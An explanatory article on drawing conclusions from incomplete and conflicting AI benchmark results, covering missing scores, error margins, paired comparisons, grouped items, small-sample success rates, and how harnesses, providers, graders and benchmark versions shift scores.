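# Drawing conclusions about AI capabilities from incomplete benchmark results

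## What a benchmark result records, and why results are partial and disagree

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which companies and researchers use to compare AI systems. Each question or task in it is an item. A model, meaning the trained system itself, does not receive an item directly. A layer of software, the harness, sends the model its prompt, supplies any tools the test allows, enforces limits on time or length, and usually grades the output. The score is in most cases the share of items with a correct answer. For a benchmark of $n$ items, where $x_i$ is 1 if the model gets item $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

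$$s = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n}.$$

A benchmark result records what one system did on one list of items under one set-up. Readers mostly want to know about the system's capability, meaning what it can do across a stated range of tasks and conditions. Nearly all of those tasks are outside the benchmark, so evaluators look at many benchmarks, and the results often disagree.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a long table of results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, Astra scored 57.2% with tools allowed, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. But Astra debuted in first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one estimate of each model's general capability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra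 leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported ECI scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1.

Newer figures have not removed the conflict. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave Astra an index value of 169 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). (Epoch refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's value can change without the model being retested, and in November Epoch also changed its statistical method.) By then Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, however, it scored 51.4%, below the 53.9% scored by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

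Of the 17 rows in OpenAI's table that have scores for both Astra and Fable 5.1, Humanity's Last Exam is one of two where Astra does not lead. The other is a composite index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models. Astra trailed by about five points on that index at launch, but six days later both models scored 53 on a revised version.

### Why so many scores are missing

A score matrix is a table with models as rows and benchmarks as columns. Here is part of OpenAI's, with scores in percent and a dash where OpenAI published no score. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, Terminal-Bench Science contains research tasks done at a command line, and LifeSciBench contains biology problems. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks.

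| Model | Humanity's Last Exam (tools) | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench Science | ExploitBench | LifeSciBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2 | 96.0 | 64.6 | 100.0 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 94.6 | 22.4 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0 | 93.7 | 52.6 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6 | 93.7 | 30.0 | 70 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 95.3 | – | – | – |

The full table covers six models on 40 measures, and 91 of its 240 cells are empty. Astra has all 40 scores, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has eight.

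Some scores are missing because the benchmark is new. For the launch, OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Older models and other companies' models will get scores on it only if someone with access and money tests them. So far, its row includes only OpenAI's two models.

Some results are missing because the benchmark is saturated. On GPQA Diamond, all six models score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Epoch AI points out that near 0% or 100%, models with widely different capabilities get similar scores, so another run on such a benchmark adds little information. Runs can also be expensive. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a system has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that testing Astra on it cost about $26,000 in one configuration.

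Sometimes a developer doesn't report a score, and the reason it is missing is part of the evidence for estimating it. OpenAI printed no Humanity's Last Exam result for GPT-5.6 Sol, its own previous model, and gave no reason. It did explain that it left Anthropic's Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because the models refuse most of the questions. Those missing scores reflect safeguards and aren't evidence of inability. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may select results that make their models look good. It tries to reduce this bias by running tests itself and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable.

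### Four explanations for a conflict

Two results can conflict because of chance, because the test conditions differed, because the benchmarks test different abilities, or because a score does not reflect the ability the benchmark is named for. More than one of these causes can apply to the same pair of results.

Chance affects benchmark scores because a model's answers vary from run to run and because a benchmark includes only some of the items its makers could have written. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. Noise of that size could reorder the top of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark in OpenAI's table, where Astra has 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 73.7%. The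 Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a larger change in the same table, where Fable 5.1's figure on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went from 87.8% to 78% after publication. By 5 September it was back at 87.8%. These changes look more like edits to the table than chance variation. On Humanity's Last Exam, chance alone could hardly produce a gap of 7.8 points if both models answered all 2,500 questions.

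Test conditions can affect scores far more. On ARC-AGI-3, the same Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. OpenAI's table lists the 99.9% score.

The label "with tools" can also cover many different setups. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, lists the tools for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as web search, web page fetching and code execution. The model could use up to three million tokens (word fragments), and the harness condensed the text every 50,000 tokens. The model scored 64.7% with this setup and 56.8% without it. This 7.9-point difference is almost exactly the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra. OpenAI does not list the tools it gave Astra for this row, so weaker tools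 could explain much of the gap or none of it.

Results can also disagree because models have different strengths. The order on any one test then depends on what the test contains, and both results can be correct. Epoch also calculates the index separately for single fields, and Lee found Astra at a record 170 on mathematics but at 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. An exam full of specialist knowledge may suit Fable 5.1. Different strengths don't explain every disagreement, though. In OpenAI's table, Astra beats Fable 5.1 on all five coding measures where both have scores, so OpenAI's figures and Epoch's software-engineering index disagree about what is nominally the same ability.

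The last possibility is that the score measures something other than what it is labeled as measuring. A model may have met the test items during training, which is called contamination. OpenAI had this worry about ExploitBench, whose vulnerabilities are old enough to have appeared in training data, so it built a version from recent ones. On that version, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. These scores don't show how much of the drop came from contamination, because harder items and tighter conditions also contributed. OpenAI warns that some of the new vulnerabilities may not permit a full attack at all, and that Sol's 5.5% is partly due to a limit of 300 turns. Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

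The equivalent danger on Humanity's Last Exam is that a model searches the web and finds the answers. Anthropic blocked known sites that discuss the exam, had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had looked it up. OpenAI doesn't describe its precautions in its post, but laxer ones would have raised Astra's score, so they can't explain why Astra scored lower. The likelier causes are the tools and a real difference in ability, and the post doesn't contain enough information to choose between them.

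### Why the same scores fit many claims

Even if every score were precise, reproducible and free of contamination, we would still have to ask what the scores are evidence for. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, approaches this question through a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955.

Every emerald examined before some time $t$ is green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Now call an emerald "grue" if it is examined before $t$ and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same observations fit the claim that all emeralds are grue. The first claim predicts that the next emerald, examined after $t$, will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. We can't tell from the observations alone which claim is right.

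A benchmark result can fit several descriptions of what a model can do, and this is easy to miss because each description sounds ordinary. Suppose a model does well on a set of legal questions, each supplied with the relevant text. We could describe this as success at general legal reasoning, at answering legal questions with supplied text, or at recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every scored item, but they lead to different predictions about how the model would do if a lawyer asked for a memo that required finding the current law, comparing sources and citing them.

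More data of the same kind does not help, which a small calculation makes plain. In an invented example, a benchmark has 200 legal questions with the statute printed above each one, and a model gets 180 right. Claim A is that the model answers 90% of legal questions correctly. Claim B is that it answers 90% correctly when the prompt contains the statute and 40% when it doesn't. Both claims give the 180 correct answers exactly the same probability, so the result favours neither, and another 2,000 questions with the statute attached would leave the two claims level. Now give the model ten questions without the statute, and say it gets four right. There are 210 ways to choose which four, so the probability of that result is

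$$210 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1^6 \approx 0.00014 \quad \text{under A}, \qquad 210 \times 0.4^4 \times 0.6^6 \approx 0.25 \quad \text{under B}.$$

The ten questions favour claim B by a factor of about 1,800. What counts is whether an item falls where the rival claims disagree.

Goodman answered his riddle by saying that people rightly prefer predicates they have used successfully in past predictions, as they have "green" and not "grue". Reynolds does not rely on this answer and instead asks evaluators to state the rule they use to extend a result, so that others can look for cases that would break it. This request has a history in AI research, where Raji and colleagues argued in 2021, by Reynolds's summary, that broad claims based on benchmarks routinely go beyond the specific tasks the benchmarks contain.

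Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included the two models at the top of the ECI, but none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A top rank on the index therefore doesn't show that a model can do the job of the people who compile it.

### Writing a claim so that someone can check it

A remedy is to write down what a result covers before extending it. Reynolds compares studies on five fields: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. If two studies differ in any of these, extending a result from one to the other requires separate evidence for that difference. This matters even more when someone combines several studies into one argument. Here is the record for Astra's score on Humanity's Last Exam, including what OpenAI did not specify.

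| Field | What it specifies | Astra's 57.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The system, with its version and settings | GPT-6 Astra at whichever effort setting scored highest, in OpenAI's research environment or through its programming interface |
| Population of cases | The items or tasks the claim is about | Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions; OpenAI does not confirm that it used all of them |
| Conditions | Harness, tools, limits, safeguards | "With tools"; OpenAI does not name the tools, the limits or any blocked websites |
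| Outcome | The quantity and how the grader arrives at it | Score in percent; OpenAI does not name the grader |
| Period | When the test took place | Published in September 2026; OpenAI gives no date for the run |

The object field matters because the model name in a results table may not identify exactly what was tested. In the same table, OpenAI's "Fable" scores on two benchmarks come from Claude Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Astra's scores come from a research set-up whose output, according to OpenAI, may differ slightly from that of the ChatGPT customers use.

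Astra's place on the ECI has the same object, Astra, but differs in the other fields. The population is the set of benchmarks for which Epoch has scores, with at least four per model. The conditions vary from benchmark to benchmark. The outcome is a position on a scale where only the differences between models are meaningful, and Astra's value was 166 in one edition and 169 in another. Astra can therefore trail on one exam, with one unnamed set of tools, and still lead on the ECI. The two results conflict when someone treats 57.2%, a score on 2,500 questions, as a measure of general capability, which covers every task that anyone might set.

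## Working out how far chance could move a score

Suppose a model scores 65% on a benchmark of 200 items. The score will probably shift a little if the evaluator runs the same items again, and more if the evaluator writes 200 new items of the same kind, since the new set may be easier or harder. The right margin of error depends on whether the reader has in mind a rerun of the same items or a new set.

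In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report defines benchmark accuracy as the expected share of correct answers on exactly the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as the expected share on the wider population of items that the benchmark represents.

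Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for someone who claims only that Fable 5.1 beats Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, or for a developer checking whether an update has broken anything on a fixed set of tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two more examples where nobody cares about other questions of the same kind: a driving theory test with published questions, and famous open problems. But someone who claims that Fable 5.1 is better at expert-level questions needs generalized accuracy, because the next such question won't come from the exam. Most of the conclusions people want are about generalized accuracy, which has the larger margin of error.

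### Two margins for one score

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gets item $i$ right on a single run. The evaluator runs each of the $n$ items $K$ times and averages everything. With the items fixed, only the variation between runs matters. One run on item $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails and largest if it succeeds half the time. The variance of the average is then

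$$\text{benchmark accuracy:}\quad \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K}.$$

For generalized accuracy the items are a sample too, so the spread of the $p_i$ comes in:

$$\text{generalized accuracy:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{K}\right].$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. In an invented case, a model always solves half of 200 items, solves another 30% of them half the time, and never solves the remaining 20%. Its expected score is 65%. The mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.075 and the variance of the $p_i$ is 0.1525, which gives these margins in percentage points:

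| Runs per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.8 | ±6.6 |
| 5 | ±1.7 | ±5.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±5.4 |

More runs divide only the 0.075 by $K$. They give a more precise estimate of how the model does on these 200 items, but no information about items that the benchmark's makers didn't write. Adding new items is a much more efficient way to estimate generalized accuracy. Running 272 items once would give the same ±5.7 points as running 200 items five times, and would take 272 answers instead of 1,000.

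In practice the $p_i$ are unknown and can't be determined from a single run, because a right answer could mean that the model always solves the item or that it got lucky. The familiar formula $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$ needs only the score $s$ and the number of items $n$. For a score of 65% on 200 items, it leads to a margin of ±6.6 points, which is correct for generalized accuracy after one run but too wide for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, NIST got much narrower intervals from a method suited to benchmark accuracy than from the familiar formula. Some pairs of models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while their generalized accuracies remain indistinguishable.

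An evaluator who has repeat runs can still misuse them. Treating the 1,000 answers in the invented case as 1,000 independent items would give ±3.0 points, which is wrong for both kinds of accuracy. Estimating run-to-run variance from the differences between the five overall scores is also unreliable. When Wang simulated this with 100 items and five runs, the estimate was about 500 times as variable as one calculated item by item.

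Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought much of this reasoning into AI evaluation from older sciences. Miller also warned against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is, just to make scores steadier. In Miller's example of a true/false test, the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model gives the same answer every time, so each $p_i$ becomes either 0 or 1. The run-to-run variation disappears, but the variance of the $p_i$ triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce that variance.

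Miller treats the items as a random draw from an unseen "super-population", but benchmark makers write and collect items and discard some, rather than drawing them at random. The larger margin therefore covers items that the same people might have produced by the same process. It does not cover the ability the benchmark is named after, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that larger item pools and tighter intervals don't change that.

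### Estimating how hard each item is

The formulas so far treat items as interchangeable draws. Keller and colleagues also use generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), a standard technique in other fields, which estimate a difficulty for each item along with an ability for each AI model. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $p_{mi}$ is the probability that AI model $m$ solves item $i$, $\theta_m$ is the AI model's ability and $b_i$ is the easiness of the item. The logarithm of the odds turns a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value. The method is "mixed" because it estimates each $\theta_m$ separately but assumes that the $b_i$ come from a common bell curve. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) has a small example, a comparison of AI models that answered yes/no questions about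 200 papers. There the bell curve describes how the papers differ.

Getting generalized accuracy from such a model also requires averaging the success probability over all items. For example, if $\sigma = 2$, an invented AI model with $\theta = 2$ succeeds 88% of the time on an item of average easiness, but its average over all items is only about 78%, because hard items lower its chances by more than easy items can raise them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) estimates this average by simulating many draws from the bell curve and averaging the probabilities. It also checks for groups of results that are all right or all wrong, which can break the fit. If an AI model solves everything, a larger $\theta$ always fits the data better, so the estimate grows without limit. This is a problem because people will want to use the method on nearly saturated benchmarks.

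The extra assumptions can make estimates more precise. Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA Diamond, according to NIST, the GLMM gave about the same generalized accuracies as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The added precision is real only if the assumptions are roughly right. The simple version above assumes that each AI model has a single ability, that item difficulties follow a bell curve, and that items have no remaining connection once ability and difficulty are accounted for. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found evidence of such connections. NIST says that GLMMs offer some ways to check their assumptions, which simple averages don't.

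The item difficulty estimates can also be used to check a benchmark's difficulty labels. GPQA Diamond's question writers labeled their questions by difficulty, from hard undergraduate level to expert level. These labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models, and the median estimated difficulty was nearly the same for every label. NIST suggests that people and AI models may find different questions hard, or that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. Either way, a model's success on the expert-level questions is weaker evidence of its ability than the label suggests.

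A GLMM also separates the two sources of variance in the formula for generalized accuracy. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: Penguins in a Table, which consists of word problems about small tables, and Formal Fallacies, which asks whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with Formal Fallacies, results on Penguins varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions. Repeat runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the Formal Fallacies score more than in the Penguins score, which would benefit more from new questions.

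### Comparing two models on the same items

If two models answer the same items, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of the luck in the choice of items cancels out of the difference. To use this, the evaluator takes the difference $d_i$ between the two models' results on each item and works out the margin from those:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d_i)}{n}}.$$

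In another invented case, model A gets 130 of 200 items right and model B gets 144, a gap of 7 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests gives a margin of ±9.1 points, so the gap could easily be chance. If the item-level results show that both models solved 124 items, both failed 50, A alone solved 6 and B alone solved 20, the paired margin is ±4.9 points, and the evaluator can conclude that B is ahead. Both calculations use the same answers, but the paired one needs results for each item, which developers often leave out of their tables.

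When item-level results are missing, Wang offers a rule of thumb based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per item, the paired standard error of the difference between two models is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. If Fable 5.1 and Astra both answered all of Humanity's Last Exam, the margin for the gap between them would be about ±1.9 points, or ±2.7 without any benefit from pairing. Both margins are far smaller than the 7.8-point gap between their scores.

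Extra runs also help a paired comparison more than they help a single score. Pairing cancels the question difficulty that both models share, so most of the remaining variation is usually randomness in the answers, which averaging over runs reduces. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models near 50%, an unpaired comparison with one run needs a gap of about 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang measured this only on tests with right and wrong answers, and how much of the variation comes from randomness in the answers depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, another coding test, differences between items outweighed that randomness at a low temperature.

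Evaluators can do this arithmetic before paying for a test. Miller gives the number of independent items needed to detect a true gap of $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' success probabilities, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the models' average run-to-run variances. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the two $z$ values add up to 2.8. With no run-to-run variation and $\omega^2 = 1/9$, which Miller considers reasonable, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items, far more than many benchmarks for difficult tasks have.

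All of these margins assume the grading is correct. If the grader is a language model that, for example, scores long answers too highly, a wordier model will get a steady advantage, and adding more items will only make that advantage look more certain. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that high agreement between the AI grader and human graders doesn't remove this danger. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends having people grade a sample of the answers, using that sample to estimate the AI grader's bias, and correcting both the score and its margin.

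### Items that come in groups

Ten questions about one passage give a less precise score than ten questions about ten passages, since a model that misreads the one passage may fail all ten. Miller recalculated the standard errors for several benchmarks to account for questions grouped this way. The adjusted standard error was about three times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, but only 10% larger for RACE-H, another reading test.

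How much a group costs depends on its size $m$ and on $\rho$, the correlation between results for items from the same source. Grouping multiplies the variance by roughly

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns templates of school arithmetic problems into many variants, and found that $\rho$ was about 0.74. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the multiplier is 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. In repeated draws, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed the same width throughout, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu tested only one small model on this benchmark, and $\rho$ might differ for a stronger one.

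The effect is weaker on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. The project a task comes from accounts for only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects estimate a system's overall score only about as precisely as 26 tasks picked at random.

An adjustment computed from the test results fails when there are very few groups. If all 40 tasks come from one project, the evaluator can't see how projects differ, and intervals that Qiu built by resampling whole projects never contained the true score. The evaluator has to estimate that difference from other data. Qiu estimated $\rho$ from the public results of ten earlier systems and, for samples from two or more projects, predicted the increase in spread for a typical new system to within 3%.

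### Ten runs of a simulated attack

Some of the most consequential tests have hardly any items at all. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By May a newer checkpoint, meaning a later version of the same model, had completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

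The success rate doubled, but on ten runs each. The ±1.96 standard errors used so far rest on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies and found that this approximation makes the intervals too narrow. Even with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. At a score of 0% or 100% the margin shrinks to nothing, as if the result were certain. For a single success rate they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a score $s$ on $n$ runs, with $z = 1.96$, is

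$$\frac{s+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

This puts the first checkpoint's success rate between 11% and 60% and the second's between 31% and 83%. The intervals overlap widely, but comparing the two results directly is a better test of whether the checkpoints differ. Given nine successes in 20 runs, two equally good checkpoints would split them at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, $p \approx 0.37$), so chance could easily produce the difference.

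That isn't evidence that the checkpoints are equal. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is overly cautious on small samples. Their Bayesian alternative, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, gives a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint is better. Outside these 20 runs, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the newer checkpoint as much stronger than the earlier one, and the newer checkpoint also completed a second AISI network that the earlier one hadn't. So the newer checkpoint is probably better, but the scores of 3 and 6 alone are weak evidence of that. AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of confirming a true rise from 30% to 60%.

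More runs would still test only this one network. In the earlier formulas, $n$ is 1 and $K$ is 10, and a single item gives no information about how success varies between networks. AISI also counts the steps completed, which helps somewhat because a count gives more information per run than a pass or fail. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model at the time.

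Statistical advice for samples this small is sparse. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. Arawjo warns that the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results to see how much the average moves, is unreliable below 100 items. Arawjo also warns that the Bayesian method for paired comparisons gets worse above about 125 items.

### "It can" and "it cannot"

For some decisions, the success rate matters less than whether the model can do the task at all. A success is then much stronger evidence than a failure, because one success shows that the task is possible under the test conditions, provided someone has checked that the grader was right and that the model had no leaked answer or outside help. Wang makes the same point about open problems: if a model solved an important one, nobody would object to a sample size of one. But one success in ten runs leaves the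 success rate uncertain, since it is compatible with any rate from 0.3% to 45%.

A run of failures never proves that a task is impossible. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of ten failures in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 26%. Ten straight failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. (This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided interval is 31%.) Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 straight failures. This matters especially when an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs of a test, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

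The limit also applies only to the model version, harness, budget and task in the test. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and so hadn't shown what it could do in the rest. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI gave its models up to 100 million tokens and expects larger budgets to bring further gains. Neither network had active defenders, and AISI doesn't claim that the model could break into a well-defended one.

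A larger token budget alone can overturn the conclusion that a model cannot do a task. In a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, but not the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time.

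## Finding out why the same model gets different scores

When two scores for the same model differ by more than chance allows, the cause is usually a difference in set-up. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives an old example. Meta's LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, from evaluators who used different harnesses.

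The harness is one of several things that can change a model's score. An evaluator also needs a server to run the model, sampling settings, a prompt, a machine to run the code the model writes, a grader, and a particular version of the benchmark. Some of these can change the score by a point or two, and others by tens of points.

### Servers, prompts and sampling settings

Most evaluators send each item over the internet to a provider, which may be the model's developer or, if the developer has published the model's files, any company that hosts them. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on several such open models through different providers and found that every model's score depended on the provider. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a chart of the results shows GLM-4.6 scoring about 80% at the best providers and less than 40% at the worst.

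Much of that spread comes from provider errors rather than the model's ability. Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived at once, returned empty answers, or cut answers off at a lower length limit than they advertised. In this experiment, Epoch counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. Epoch doesn't normally do this in its published results, so the chart shows what can happen if nobody checks for errors. Providers also did noticeably worse with newer models, whose scores people are most eager to see.

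Published scores sometimes count failed requests as wrong answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that when Epoch tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 290 FrontierMath problems, requests for 21 of them still failed after at least ten retries, and Epoch counted them as wrong. The published score was 10%. It would have been about 11% if the model had done as well on those 21 problems as on the rest, and 17% if it had solved them all.

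Prompts and sampling settings usually matter less for current models on simple tests. Four popular software packages for running GPQA Diamond use four different prompts, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied both with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch found that these differences were not statistically significant on 198 questions, and scores varied about as much when it changed nothing. The Decoder nevertheless reported the range as an effect of configuration.

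### Harnesses and computing resources

On multi-step tasks, the harness determines which tools the model has and how much of its earlier work it can see. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch doesn't specify whether these are relative changes, but The Decoder gives them as percentage points. A ten-point lead on this benchmark could therefore come entirely from the harness.

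The same harness can also help one model and hurt another. Batzner and colleagues looked at the results of two versions of Anthropic's Opus model on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Switching from the CORE-Agent harness to Claude Code reduced the cost for both versions, but it substantially raised the accuracy of one and lowered that of the other. An evaluator therefore can't make scores comparable by subtracting a fixed amount for a good harness.

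The computing resources available to a model can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks whose makers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the most generous had no limit. From the strictest setting to the most generous, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

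Fewer crashes don't account for all the extra successes. When Anthropic raised the limit from the recommended amount to three times as much, errors fell to 2.1% but the success rate stayed within noise, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4, because the model could now try approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of data-science tools, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and fit within the limit.

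The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such tests unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. It tested the effect rigorously only on its own models.

### Graders and benchmark versions

Suppose a grader accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $r$ of right ones. A model whose true score is $s$ then gets a reported score of

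$$s(1-r) + (1-s)f.$$

In a hypothetical case with $f = 10\%$ and $r = 5\%$, a weaker model's true score of 20% becomes 27% and a stronger model's true score of 80% becomes 78%, which shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 51.

Real graders can be much worse. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks, so a score of 40% on those tasks would be weak evidence of ability. Some benchmarks also use a second model to play a customer, and on one of these, the tested agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played that role.

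Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. The correction is needed because two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Caban picked the papers deliberately, so the survey doesn't show how common the omission is across the field.

Sometimes the fault is in the benchmark itself. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flagged errors, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, the hardest group.

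*The Epoch Brief* of 12 June reported that models ranked much as before but all scored higher, with Claude Fable 5 in the lead at 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. A faulty answer key marks some right answers wrong, and strong models lose the most points because they give more right answers. If someone plots an older model's score on the first version next to a newer model's score on the corrected version, part of the apparent progress will come from the correction.

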